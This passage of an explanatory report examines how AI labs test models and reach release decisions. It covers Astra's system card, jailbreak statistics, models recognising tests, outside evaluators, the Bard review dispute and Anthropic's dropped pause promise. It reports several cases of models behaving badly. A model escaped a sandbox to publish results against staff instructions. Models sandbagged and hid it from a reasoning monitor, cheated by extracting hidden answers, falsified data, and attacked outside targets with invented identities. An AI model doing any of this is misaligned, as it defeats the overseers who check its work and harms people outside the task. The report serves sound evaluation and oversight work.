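The results for monitoring were less reassuring. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), a release-day summary, acknowledged that Astra was harder to monitor than its predecessor. Astra had more control over its chain of thought, the written reasoning that monitors check for signs of trouble. When researchers told Astra to attack the trap and merely mentioned that a monitor was reading its reasoning, it wrote much less reasoning and the monitor caught fewer attacks. A monitor that also had access to Astra's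 actions caught every attack. The production system checks both, but it runs while the model works, so harm can occur before it intervenes.

### What the rise from 59% to 91.5% measures

The main figure for resistance to misuse in OpenAI's announcement was the refusal rate on a set of cybersecurity jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a model into giving forbidden help. Astra refused 91.5% (95% confidence interval 88.4–94.4%) and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 59% (53.9–64.1%). The intervals are far apart, so chance does not explain the difference.

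The choice of prompts may explain part of it. Other AI models had been instructed to write prompts that would get past GPT models, and OpenAI expected older GPT models to do badly. On the equivalent prompts about severe biological harm, GPT-5.6 Sol refused 10.3% and Astra refused 98.2%. Astra had also been trained against some of these attacker models. To check whether its resistance carried over to unfamiliar attacks, OpenAI took half the prompts from an attacker not used in that training.

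The figure also understates how well the released product is protected, because OpenAI tested only one layer of protection, with the classifiers and other production safeguards switched off.

An attacker can try more than once, however. If each jailbreak had an independent 8.5% chance of working, someone who tried eight would have about an even chance of succeeding at least once:

1 − 0.915⁸ ≈ 0.51

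Real attempts are not independent, and one successful jailbreak falls far short of a successful cyberattack. But the calculation explains why OpenAI also ran a harder test, in which an attacker could adapt over several turns and the model passed only if it gave no unsafe help in any attempt. Astra improved on earlier models on this test too.

A higher refusal rate is not always an improvement, because the model may also be refusing legitimate requests. OpenAI suggested that this might explain some of the high scores of GPT-6 Luna, which refused 87.5% of the same cybersecurity prompts, more than the larger GPT-6 Sol.

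### From the figures to the verdict

On 1 September, OpenAI concluded that Astra's safeguards "sufficiently minimize the risk of severe harm" for release. The detailed argument is in an internal Safeguards Report, which informed the Safety Advisory Group's recommendation and the leadership's decision. From the public summary in the system card, the argument appears to need at least these premises:

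| Premise | Main support | Measured or judged |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI has identified the important routes to severe harm | Scenarios such as a self-spreading attack on widely used software, or a major intrusion into the financial system | Judged |
| Astra refuses most attempts to misuse it | 91.5% of cybersecurity jailbreaks refused | Measured, for those prompts |
| Other safeguards stop most of what gets past the refusals | Attacks on the whole system by OpenAI and four outside companies | Partly measured |
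| Real attackers will do no better than the testers | Testers had information that ordinary users lack | Judged |
| Astra will rarely attack anything by itself, and monitors will limit the damage if it does | No attempts in the trap; tests of the monitors | Partly measured |
| The risk that remains is small enough | No published estimate | Judged |

The third premise matters a great deal because OpenAI relies on layers of safeguards. Suppose Astra fails to refuse 8.5% of jailbreaks and the classifiers would miss 5%. If the two layers fail independently, about 0.4% get past both (8.5% × 5%). If every jailbreak that gets past the classifiers also gets past the model, 5% get past both, about 12 times as many. A cleverly disguised request could easily get past both. For biological risks, OpenAI trains the model and the classifiers separately to make shared failures less likely.

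Testing the whole system is better than multiplying the layers. Four private companies attacked Astra with its safeguards on and could see which stage had blocked them. None found a jailbreak that met OpenAI's severity criteria. OpenAI's own automated attacks, which could also read Astra's reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, found new ways to get help with exploits, and the company added countermeasures. These results support the view that misuse would be difficult, but they also make it likely that more jailbreaks remain, as OpenAI accepts.

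No test could establish the last premise. In the diving example, the company estimated 0.05 serious injuries a year and had decided in advance that this rate counted as low. OpenAI did not publish an estimate of how likely a catastrophic cyberattack using Astra would be, or say how high that likelihood would have to be for it to refuse to release the model. The announcement doesn't give a pass mark for the refusal rate, so a reader cannot tell whether 85% would have been enough.

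A company can set a standard for release without calculating the probability of a catastrophe. It could commit, for example, to delaying a release if outside testers find a jailbreak that works across many tasks within a set number of hours. Critics could then check the decision against the standard. OpenAI does have reasonable grounds for not giving a probability, since nobody has a record of past catastrophes of this kind from which to calculate one, and a precise-looking number could mislead the executive who reads it. Its internal report may well contain pass marks that the public summary leaves out, since some details would help attackers.

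This was harder because the framework had no standard for Critical models. In its September announcement, OpenAI said Astra's safeguards had to "robustly prevent" misuse and "rapidly detect and contain" harmful actions by the model. These aims are sensible, but a reviewer can't tell from them how much prevention is enough. The announcement still linked to the April 2025 framework, which OpenAI had said in August it would revise.

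### Safety cases

The table of premises is a sketch of a safety case. Operators in industries such as nuclear power and railways have long used safety cases to show that a system is safe enough for a particular use and setting. The writer states the main claim, divides it into smaller claims, and attaches evidence and assumptions to each. A reviewer can then challenge a specific claim, such as that two safeguards are independent, instead of arguing about whether the system seems safe overall.

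A threshold check is simpler. The company tests whether a model has a particular ability and uses the result to decide what to do next. The check is quick enough to repeat for every model, and a company that has set the threshold in advance cannot easily change it when a result is inconvenient.

Threshold checks and safety cases treat missing evidence differently. Suppose a dangerous model scores below the threshold on a biology test because the testers gave it poor instructions. Under a threshold check, the review of that risk ends there. In a safety case, the company would have to argue that the model cannot help a novice make a weapon, and a reviewer could ask how the testers know the score reflects the model's full ability. A threshold check can be made more cautious, but someone has to think of each precaution. For example, OpenAI counts refusals as correct answers and treats a model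 as past a threshold when the company cannot rule that out.

Safety cases have weaknesses too. They take a lot of expert time, which is a problem for a company that releases a new model every few weeks. A team that knows the release date can also easily start from the conclusion that the model is safe and collect evidence for it. A long, well-organised document may then persuade an executive who has no time to check the assumptions. The method works best if the reviewers are independent of the writers and have the time to check the argument and the authority to reject it.

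OpenAI combines the two by using the thresholds to determine when it needs a detailed argument, which it then gives in the Safeguards Report. This saves effort on weak models, because the company can simply argue that they lack the ability to cause severe harm. OpenAI still relies on that argument for some of Astra's risks. The model scored below the provisional marks on all four current tests for the Critical level in biology, and the company judged it below the High level in AI self-improvement.

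OpenAI could not make that argument about cybersecurity because Astra was too capable. It had to argue instead that its safeguards would withstand attackers and that the model would behave well when nobody had told it to do harm. Both claims are harder to test than a model's ability to exploit a browser flaw, because they depend on people the testers have never met and situations the testers have not thought of.

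## What the tests behind an assessment can and cannot show

Astra never attacked the trap in OpenAI's tests. Six days after the release, OpenAI added a warning to the system card that the absence of failures did not prove the model would be reliable in other settings. A company can follow its own procedure and still reach the wrong conclusion, because even good tests cover only a small part of what will happen after release.

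### Rare failures

Suppose a chatbot fails in a proportion *p* of conversations and testers run *n* independent tests. The chance that every test is clean is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the testers see no failures, they can work out how high the failure rate would have to be for a clean result to have only a 5% chance:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

n × ln(1 − p) = ln 0.05 ≈ −3

When p is small, ln(1 − p) is almost exactly −p, so p, the upper end of the 95% confidence interval for the failure rate, is about 3/n.

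| Tests without a failure | Upper bound on the failure rate | Failures this allows in 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 300 million | 0.000001% | 1 |

The last column gives upper limits, and the true number could be zero, so a company cannot tell from 10,000 clean tests whether to expect no failures or thousands. Drug companies have the same problem when a side effect never appears in their trials. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* describes how they use 3/n to put an upper limit on its frequency.

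Apollo Research, an outside evaluator, gave Astra a simulated research task and found that the model falsified data in 17 of 10,000 runs. At that rate, a test of only 100 runs would have had an 84% chance of missing this behavior.

The rule also assumes that the tests are independent. If 10,000 tests consist of 100 questions, each reworded 100 times, they may provide little more evidence than 100 independent tests, and the bound could be close to 3%.

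Running a huge number of tests helps little if they differ from real use in some important way. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a model built to work by itself for long periods. Staff told it to post some results only on Slack, the company's messaging service, but the benchmark it was working on came with instructions to publish them on GitHub, a public site for sharing code. The model spent an hour looking for a flaw in the sandbox that blocked its access to GitHub, found one and published the results there. Earlier models had given up. OpenAI's existing tests had missed this behaviour, and more tests of the same length might never have caught it.

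OpenAI paused internal access, built new tests from the failures and added monitoring before restoring limited access. It recommends combining tests with limited, monitored use, since "no fixed evaluation suite can anticipate every behavior". The drawback is that the first failure happens in actual use. OpenAI quickly withdrew the GitHub post, but other people had already seen it and used the results.

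Another remedy is to get more information out of each test. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) estimated the probability that each question would produce a harmful answer, even when the model usually refused. They converted each probability into a score, −log(−log p), and took the ten highest. These scores fall roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of their rarity, and the researchers extended that line to predict the risk from the most dangerous question in a much larger set. When they used 900 questions to forecast misuse risk for 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

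The forecast is imprecise, but a company can use it to anticipate a failure that has not yet happened. The method assumes that real users will ask the same mix of questions as the testers. *Training Agents to Fail Predictably (2026)* points out that the forecast tends to be too low when real use includes a rare kind of input missing from the tests. Testers can instead concentrate on inputs likely to cause failures, but deliberately causing many severe failures may itself be dangerous.

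OpenAI has also tried replaying real conversations. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes the method. The researchers took ChatGPT conversations with identifying details removed, cut each one off after a user's message, and had a new model write the next reply. When the rate of a misbehaviour later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, the method had predicted the direction correctly 84% of the time. It was worse at predicting exact rates. It predicted that GPT-5.4 would pretend to search the web while using the browser as a calculator 1.7 times per 100,000 conversations, but the actual rate was 35.2.

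Replaying conversations makes the tests more realistic, but they can still miss rare failures. A failure that occurs once in 10 million conversations has about a 10% chance of appearing in a million replayed ones, yet would happen about ten times in 100 million real ones. The method also needs users' private conversations, which outside researchers rarely have. When the researchers who tested the method used an older public collection instead, the average error rose from a factor of 1.75 to 2.44.

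### Shorter testing times

In April 2025, the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had shortened its safety testing from months to days. The newspaper cited eight people familiar with the matter, according to *OpenAI cuts back on AI model safety testing (2025)*. Testers had six months for GPT-4 but only days for the reasoning model o3, according to The Decoder's *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*. One tester called the change "reckless", according to City AM's *OpenAI cuts safety tests in ‘reckless’ AI push*. The many articles that followed relied on the same Financial Times report, so they do not confirm it independently.

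OpenAI replied that automated tests had made the work more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, its head of safety systems, said the company had a good balance between speed and thoroughness. This defence is partly reasonable, because a computer can run in an afternoon tests that would take people weeks, but automation helps less when testers need to invent a new test or understand a strange result. The Financial Times also reported that OpenAI had run some of its most demanding misuse tests, which involve retraining a model on specially prepared data, only on older, less capable models.

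Outside testers have since publicly described their time limits. Apollo had three days to test Astra, including only two with high-volume access to a version whose reasoning it could read. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, also had limited time and could not complete its tests of how easily people could monitor Astra when it was working as an agent. OpenAI published both limitations in the system card.

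Companies could give testers more time, but this delays the release. They could also let testers start earlier, which OpenAI's arrangement for outside assessors to work inside the company could allow. Starting earlier causes less delay but requires the company to share an unfinished model and more of its secrets.

### Testing one version and releasing another

Testers who start early may test a different model from the one the public gets. Developers save copies of a model, called checkpoints, as they train it. A former OpenAI technical employee told the Financial Times that it was bad practice to test a checkpoint and release a later version. OpenAI replied that the checkpoints were nearly identical to the final models.

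That may be true of most abilities, but a small change can still affect a particular safeguard. How close the tested version is to the final one also varies. Apollo tested a near-final version of Astra, while METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, had access to the final version of the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol.

Test results also depend on the instructions and safeguards around a model. OpenAI tested whether its models would do things such as make unauthorised purchases while carrying out office tasks. GPT-5.6 Sol caused such unintended outcomes in 18.8% of tests. The figure fell to 8.0% with instructions that tell the model when to ask for approval. Only the second figure describes the product, because users get those instructions by default. Tests of dangerous abilities, however, often use a version with fewer safeguards, because refusals would hide what the model can do.

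A test of the right version can also go out of date. Williams and colleagues found that the typical rate of misbehaviour varied more during a model's time in public use than between one model and the next. Changes in the model's instructions or in what people used it for may explain some of this variation.

A company can repeat its tests on the final version and after every significant change. This takes little effort for automated tests but a lot for tests that need experts. It also puts the most important tests just before the release date, when fixing a problem is most likely to cause a delay, and any fix creates another version to test.

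### Models that recognise a test

A model may also behave differently because it detects that it is being tested. If it behaved safely only during tests, the results would overstate its safety.

Tests are often easy for a model to recognise. Williams and colleagues asked GPT-5.2 whether transcripts of its own work came from tests or from real use. It classified 98.9–100% of the transcripts from conventional tests as tests, compared with 5.4% of those from real conversations. Typical clues were exam-style questions and requests to save the answer in a file called "solution.py".

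Recognising a test when asked is different from thinking about it unprompted. But in tests of whether GPT-5.2 would deceive or cheat, its written reasoning mentioned being tested in 1.2–26.8% of cases, compared with 0.018% of real conversations.

Models' awareness of being tested seems to be growing. Astra's reasoning mentioned being tested in about half of Apollo's samples at the highest reasoning setting, and in 41% at the next setting down, compared with 28% for the older GPT-5.5. Because Astra showed this awareness so often and Apollo had so little time, Apollo concluded that the low rates of misbehaviour it saw were not substantial evidence about the model's alignment.

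OpenAI checked how much awareness of being tested might have affected one of its model comparisons. It replayed 54,218 internal coding tasks and found 53% fewer serious flags for misbehaviour with Astra than with GPT-5.6 Sol. When it excluded every task in which either model had mentioned a test, the difference was about 57%. This is reassuring, but the check could only exclude cases where a model had written down its suspicion.

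Astra also has greater control over its written reasoning, which makes deliberate underperformance harder to detect. OpenAI told the model to do badly on a test of dangerous knowledge and to hide that it was doing so. A monitor that read its reasoning caught less than 11% of the deliberate errors, compared with nearly all of GPT-5.6 Sol's. When OpenAI mentioned the monitor without asking Astra to avoid it, the model did not hide what it was doing in this test. OpenAI concluded that it probably could not reliably catch a model that tried to underperform secretly. If so, a score below a capability threshold would be weak evidence that a model lacked the ability.

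OpenAI still considered the release justified because Astra had respected restrictions more often than its predecessor in behavioural tests. The improvement was large and appeared in several kinds of test. But a model may recognise tests like these, so the better results cannot fully compensate for weaker monitoring.

The main remedy is to make tests look like ordinary use. In the replayed ChatGPT conversations, signs of test awareness were within a factor of 2.6 of their rate in real use. Agents are harder to test this way because they read files and use online services whose state keeps changing. Giving an unreleased model access to real files and services could also cause the harm that the test is meant to predict.

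Williams and colleagues therefore had a second model imitate these tools' responses. That model had access to the original code, past responses and read-only connections to live services. When a third model was asked to pick the real transcript from a pair, it chose the simulated one 49.5% of the time, which is close to chance. Few outsiders could build such a test, because it needs so much private material. It may also need constant improvement, because Astra showed awareness of being tested 9.6% of the time in OpenAI's replayed coding tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic.

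### From test scores to real harm

Even if a model performs as well as it can on a test, the score may be a poor guide to what people can do with its help. Many biology tests are written questions, but someone trying to make a virus has to handle cells, choose materials and notice when an experiment is going wrong.

Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026) tested this directly in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*. They recruited 153 people with little laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned 77 to use AI models as well as the internet and 76 to use only the internet. The models, from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, had their safety classifiers switched off.

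Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions in a real laboratory. They worked alone on five tasks that together modelled the process of building a virus from a known genetic sequence. The researchers gave them goals but no instructions, and the participants had to work out which materials to request from a list that included irrelevant ones. Assessors did not know which group a participant belonged to.

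The main measure was how many people completed the three core tasks: growing cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI succeeded (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

The AI group did show some signs of an advantage. In that group, 68.8% succeeded at growing cells, compared with 55.3% of the other group, though this difference narrowly missed statistical significance. The researchers also tracked 22 intermediate steps, and a larger share of the AI group reached the step in 21 of them. Pooling the tasks after the trial, the researchers estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62.

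The trial therefore gives good evidence against a very large effect from the models of mid-2025, but it cannot rule out a moderate one, because so few people finished the core tasks that chance could have hidden a real difference. Both groups rated YouTube as their most helpful resource, and the models often suggested the wrong DNA sequences and materials. Newer models may make fewer of these mistakes, and a trained biologist might benefit more from using a model than a novice would.

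More trials like this would help, but they need a laboratory, many volunteers and months of work. This one ended in August 2025, and its results came out in February 2026, after companies had released newer models. An eight-week trial also would not fit into a testing period of a few days.

Companies therefore have to act on test scores before they know how well the scores predict harm. OpenAI treated Astra as High in biology based on written tests and acknowledged that laboratory studies might change that conclusion. This is sensible when the possible harm is severe, because OpenAI can relax unnecessary safeguards later. Until then, the model may needlessly refuse requests from legitimate researchers.

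### Testers from outside the company

Government institutes and independent evaluators can look for problems that a company's own staff did not think to test for. They also have less to gain from an on-time release.

The UK AI Security Institute gave Astra difficult cybersecurity exercises in which internet access appeared to have been left on by accident. In 60 of 499 runs, Astra went beyond the exercise and took malicious actions against outside targets. In some cases it invented identities to try to trick open-source developers into accepting malicious code. When the instructions ruled out internet access more explicitly, it still took such actions in 2 of 500 runs. Everything was simulated, so nobody was harmed.

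This does not contradict the clean result in OpenAI's own trap, because the temptations were different, but a reader who saw only OpenAI's result would have had a much more favorable view of the model. Astra often considered that the institute's environment might be simulated, however, and it may have attacked only because it thought nothing was real. The institute began further experiments to find out.

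Outside testers can also show that a score is unreliable. In June 2026, METR (2026) tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the time a skilled person needs for tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. The model cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same set-up. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that revealed the expected answer.

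| How METR treated the cheating | Estimated time horizon |
|---|---|
| As failure | About 11 hours |
| Left out of the results | 71 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours |

METR considered none of these figures robust. It still judged that the model was below OpenAI's Critical level for AI self-improvement, based partly on other test scores that OpenAI had given it.

METR had good access by the standards of outside testing, including the final model, a version without the usual restrictions, and the model's unedited reasoning. In return, it signed a non-disclosure agreement, and OpenAI's communications and legal teams had to approve its public account. METR understood that these teams would check only for confidential information, and it changed none of its conclusions. But OpenAI had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, so METR warned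 readers not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

A right to publish without the company's approval would make such reports more trustworthy, but companies might then share less with the testers. METR supported trying the informal arrangement first, without the extra friction of formal oversight. It also considers traditional testing before release, including under this arrangement, unable to show whether future models that misbehave less are safer or have learned to avoid detection. Evaluators would need deep access to the company's internal systems to tell the difference.

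## Changing the assessment or its rules

OpenAI's legal team reviewed METR's account of GPT-5.6 Sol and left its conclusions unchanged. An assessment written inside a company also goes through several people before it reaches the person who decides, and any of them can change it.

In the medicines case, 15 of 500 answers gave too high a dose for a child. Suppose a pharmacist rechecks those 15 and finds that four of the doses were right for the weight the parent had given, so the count falls to 11. This change corrects a finding, and anyone with the 500 answers can check the correction.

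If the count stays at 15 but the head of the review group lowers the rating or deletes the advice to wait, the evidence is the same. A reader can evaluate the change only by comparing the reasoning behind the two judgements.

A company can also change the rule. Suppose it bars any product that gets more than 1% of doses dangerously wrong, and then raises the limit to 5%. The chatbot, with a failure rate of 3%, now passes, although neither it nor the assessment has changed. This kind of change is the hardest to notice from the assessment alone, because the assessment may be entirely accurate. The new limit also applies to every later product.

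### The assessment of Bard

Google hesitated over chatbots for years before it released Bard. It announced one called Meena in 2020 but held it back as too risky, according to three people cited in the New York Times report that Communications Today reprinted. In response to OpenAI's release of ChatGPT in November 2022, Google's senior leaders had declared a "code red" by December and were willing to take more risk, according to Bloomberg's *Google’s Rush to Win in AI Led to Ethical Lapses, Employees Say* (2023).

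Kent Walker, Google's top lawyer, then met research and safety executives who sat on the company's Advanced Technology Review Council. He told them that the chief executive, Sundar Pichai, was pushing hard to release Google's AI, and that they should fast-track AI projects. Some replied that they would maintain safety standards. Jen Gennai, the director of the Responsible Innovation group, attended the meeting and later summed up Walker's message to her staff as "This is the company priority" and "What are your concerns? Let's get in line," according to a recording that the Times reviewed.

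Gennai's group had already documented concerns that chatbots could give false information, harm users who became emotionally attached to them, and help people carry out mass harassment online. One employee who tried Bard shortly before its release wrote that its advice on landing a plane would regularly have led to a crash. Another wrote that its answers on scuba diving "would likely result in serious injury or death". In February 2023, an employee posted a message asking Google not to launch Bard, and nearly 7,000 people viewed the message.

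In March, two reviewers from Gennai's group submitted a risk evaluation that recommended blocking Bard's release. They had taken its safeguards into account and still thought it was not ready. Gennai then removed the recommendation and played down the severity of the risks, according to two people familiar with the process. Google opened Bard to some users on 21 March.

Gennai gave a different account of her changes. She told the Times that she had "corrected inaccurate assumptions, and actually added more risks and harms that needed consideration". She also said that because Bard was an experiment, reviewers were not supposed to advise on whether to proceed. She told Bloomberg that the decision was not hers alone. She said she sent the expanded analysis to senior leaders in product, research and business, and that they approved a limited launch with more training, stronger guardrails and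 disclaimers.

| | People familiar with the review | Gennai |
|---|---|---|
| **The reviewers' advice** | Two reviewers recommended blocking the release, and Gennai removed the recommendation | Reviewers were not supposed to advise on this |
| **The risks** | She played down their severity | She corrected assumptions and added risks |
| **The decision** | She overruled the evaluation | A group of senior leaders decided |

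Both sides accept that Gennai changed the analysis after the reviewers submitted it and that Google released Bard soon afterwards. In the published accounts, she does not deny removing the recommendation and defends leaving it out.

The two accounts of the risks may both be true. Suppose the reviewers listed five risks and rated two of them severe. An editor could lengthen the list by adding three more risks, but weaken the warning by lowering the two severe ratings to moderate.

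The dispute about who decided depends partly on the word "overruled", which Bloomberg used for Gennai's revision of the document. The senior leaders overruled the reviewers only if they knew the reviewers had advised blocking the release, and neither news report establishes that they knew. Gennai said she passed on "the resulting analysis", which suggests the leaders received her version, but they may also have seen the original. Neither version is public, and the claims about her edits come from unnamed sources.

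### Telling a correction from a softened warning

Gennai did not necessarily do anything wrong by editing the evaluation, since correcting staff is part of a review head's job. Two reviewers may misread a test, or rate a harm more severely than their colleagues rated the same harm in another product.

One way to judge a revision is to check whether new evidence appeared between the two versions. A repaired filter and a successful retest would justify a lower rating for the medicines chatbot. Gennai pointed to Bard's guardrails, but the reviewers had already considered its safeguards, and she described the "enhanced guardrails" as part of what the leaders approved later. Nobody has reported a new test result that would explain a lower rating. An editor can honestly correct an assessment without new evidence if the reviewers made a mistake, but should then be able to identify the mistake. Gennai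 did not say publicly which assumptions were inaccurate.

It also matters who made the change and whether the original reviewers agreed. Gennai had the authority and experience to edit the evaluation, but she had heard Walker's message, and in December she had told her own group that it might have to compromise to speed up releases. This shows she was under pressure, which does not prove bad faith but is a reason to have someone else check the edits. Neither news report indicates that the two reviewers accepted her changes.

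The most important test of a change is whether the original assessment and any dissent reached the person who decided on the release. An outsider can apply this test without knowing who was right about Bard. If the senior leaders read both the advice to block the release and Gennai's reasons for rejecting that advice, they could judge for themselves, and a mistaken edit would have done little damage. If they saw only her version, they approved the release without knowing that two people who had examined Bard thought it was not ready. Deleting advice is worse in this respect than lowering a rating, because it leaves executives nothing to question.

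Executives cannot read every draft, and most edits don't need their attention. A company could require staff to send them the original draft only when someone lowers a rating or removes a recommendation against release.

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) includes a similar safeguard. Staff draft a Risk Report, and separate internal reviewers write comments on it. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer receive both. After approving the report, they must send it, the comments and their decision to the board and to the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that appoints some of the directors. If someone softened the report, the board and the trust would still see the reviewers' objections in the comments. But a manager could still pressure reviewers before they write anything. A new model can also come out between reports, which Anthropic publishes every three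 to six months.

### Lowering the standard

Google also considered lowering the standard its products had to meet. It scored each product's readiness in several categories, and child safety had to reach 100%. According to Bloomberg, Gennai said at the December meeting that fairness, Google's term for reducing bias, might not have to reach 99%, and that "80, 85 percent, or something" might be enough for a launch.

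Gennai linked the lower figure to the pace of releases. Companies have good reason to be stricter about some harms than others, but as reported, she did not argue that biased answers did less harm than Google had thought.

A published safety framework should make this harder, but the company can still rewrite the framework, as Anthropic did in February 2026.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, from September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if it could not meet a capability threshold's safeguard requirements in time. The third version, which took effect on 24 February 2026, dropped that promise. Chief executive Dario Amodei and the board unanimously approved the change, according to a Slashdot summary of TIME's reporting.

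Suppose Anthropic develops a model that could help an expert team make a new kind of biological weapon, and its safeguards are too weak to contain the risk. Under the old policy, Anthropic was supposed to hold the model back. Under the new one, it must at least keep its current protections and extend them to this danger. It can then go ahead if it judges that the benefits justify the remaining risk and explains why in a Risk Report. If a major part of its argument is that other companies' models pose similar risks, the board and the trust must approve the report.

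Anthropic still promises to delay in two situations. Both involve a model that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018 to 2024 pace, into one. In the first, Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is close. In the second, it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make a strong case that the risk is contained. Neither promise covers a close race in which one competitor has weak safeguards, which is the situation Anthropic says it is preparing for.

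In its announcement, Anthropic (2026) gave several reasons for the change. The thresholds had proved ambiguous. Its models passed most quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could no longer argue strongly that the risk was low, but passing those tests did not show that the risk was high. Laboratory studies were too slow to settle the question. Anthropic had hoped that governments would act once models became dangerous, but the political climate had turned against regulation. One company might also be unable to meet the strictest requirements alone. The research organisation RAND had described its highest level of security against model theft as "currently not possible".

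The policy emphasises that if a careful company stops development while its competitors continue, it falls behind and loses its ability to do safety research, and the least careful companies set the pace. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told TIME that it "wouldn't actually help anyone for us to stop training AI models", as Futurism reported.

A strict rule can also distort the findings it depends on. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by Williams and Freund published by the research organisation GovAI, describes this as one of the arguments for the change. Declaring that a model had crossed a threshold could have forced Anthropic to adopt very costly safeguards or to pause, so the company had an incentive not to declare it.

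On 10 February, Anthropic determined that Claude Opus 4.6 could not do the work of an entry-level researcher, and so had not reached its threshold for automating AI research. In its log of policy updates, Anthropic (2026) acknowledged that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and that the judgement was more subjective than it would like. Although it judged the threshold unmet, it published a report on the risk of sabotage by the model. Two weeks later, the new policy dropped that threshold and kept only a much higher one. The change removed the temptation to rate a model just below the lower threshold, but also the obligation to make a full safety argument once a model crossed it.

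### The critics' reply

In *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz argues that Anthropic broke its old promises, though he accepts that they may have been unworkable. Employees had told outsiders that the policy bound the company. When one critic complained that it was unclear when Anthropic would pause, Evan Hubinger, a senior employee, replied that the conditions were "very clear" and that the critic evidently had not read the policy. People relied on such assurances when deciding whether to trust Anthropic. Mowshowitz thinks breaking them makes future agreements harder, both between companies and with governments.

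Anthropic's defenders can reply that it always reserved the right to change the policy, and that the pause was always conditional. The first version contained a narrow exception for extreme emergencies. The second, from October 2024, contained a broader one, under which Anthropic might lower its own safeguards if a competitor was about to pass a threshold without equivalent safeguards.

This exception weakens the charge of a broken promise, but it also weakens Anthropic's main argument for the change. The old policy already let the company respond to a reckless competitor. The new one also allows it to reach a dangerous level first without the safeguards it once required, unless it has a clear lead or its competitors are all careful. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic used to start from strict requirements that it could relax if competitors were lax, and now starts from weaker requirements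 that it tightens if competitors are strict.

Williams and Freund disliked the new policy at first, mainly because it made Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks, but they came to see it more favourably. They argue that if Anthropic was never likely to pause, it is better to admit this and publish its reasoning than to retain a promise it would not honour. They also stress that Anthropic did not lower any safeguard already in place. They still worry that the company sets its own goals and judges its own progress. An April update eased this concern slightly by letting the trust request an outside review.

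Anthropic changed its policy much more openly than Google changed the Bard evaluation. It published the old and new versions, gave its reasons, and acted before it had reached the highest thresholds. Mowshowitz credits Anthropic for this and considers it far better than quietly changing the rules just before a release. But the new rule is still weaker than the old one, because a company that may proceed whenever it finds its own argument convincing has much less reason to finish the safeguards first.

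Anthropic had made smaller changes at more awkward moments. In 2024, it finished a round of tests three days late, then extended the interval between tests from three months to six. It disclosed the lapse and argued that the shorter interval led to rushed, lower-quality tests. In May 2025, it narrowed its ASL-3 security standard to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders, the same month it activated the ASL-3 safeguards. It said the relevant dangers involved many people getting access to an unprotected model, which was more likely to happen through a jailbreak than through theft.

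Both explanations are plausible, but when a company relaxes a rule just after failing to meet it, or just before having to comply, outsiders cannot easily tell whether the rule was wrong or merely inconvenient. Anthropic recognises this problem in one area of its 2026 policy, where it says it will try not to make its published safety goals less ambitious simply because it cannot meet them.

### Changes at other companies

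The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (July 2026) found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or abandoned promises to pause. One of the seven experts who graded the index's nine companies judged that Anthropic's retreat had "undermined safety frameworks across the board".

The dates support only part of that judgement. In April 2025, ten months before Anthropic's change, OpenAI introduced its clause about relaxing requirements in response to a competitor, so Anthropic's 2026 policy cannot have prompted it. Google DeepMind and Meta issued new versions of their frameworks in April 2026. Anthropic's example may have influenced them, but the order of events doesn't prove it.

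The competitor clauses are a problem even if no company copied another. For example, companies A and B might each promise strict safeguards unless the other releases a dangerous model without them. If A's safeguards fall short, B may relax its own, and A can then cite B's lower standard next time. The conditions OpenAI attached to its clause limit this, but the experts still saw a danger of a race to the bottom.

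Companies can also weaken a framework by removing a kind of harm from it. Fortune (2025) reported criticism that OpenAI's 2025 revision had made testing for disinformation risks voluntary. According to Williams and Freund, Anthropic's new policy dropped radiological and nuclear risks, along with references to cyber operations, without explaining why. A company can also interpret a framework more leniently without changing the text, as critics accuse OpenAI of doing with GPT-5.3-Codex.

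The index has limits as evidence. Axios, in *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026), noted that the institute has long campaigned for strong action on AI risk and that several of its experts share its concerns. The experts also relied mainly on public documents. However, the finding that companies weakened their promises depends less on the experts' opinions than the grades do, because anyone can compare the old and new versions of a published framework.

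Despite the retreat, Anthropic received the highest mark for its safety framework, a B−. Four of the nine companies graded, DeepSeek, Z.ai, Alibaba Cloud and Mistral, had not published a framework, so they had no such promises to weaken. Criticising only companies that change their promises could encourage others to make none.

### Scores that changed after publication

A company can also revise its figures after the release decision, when customers and researchers are already using them. OpenAI published its GPT-6 Astra announcement shortly after 2 p.m. Eastern Time on 3 September 2026, withdrew it, and republished it later that afternoon with different scores. Forlini (2026) compared archived copies of the page in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*.

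| Score | First version | Republished version | Evening of 4 September |
|---|---|---|---|
| Astra, hallucination rate (lower is better) | 4.2% | 2% | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol, hallucination rate | 12.2% | 9.4% | 12.2% |
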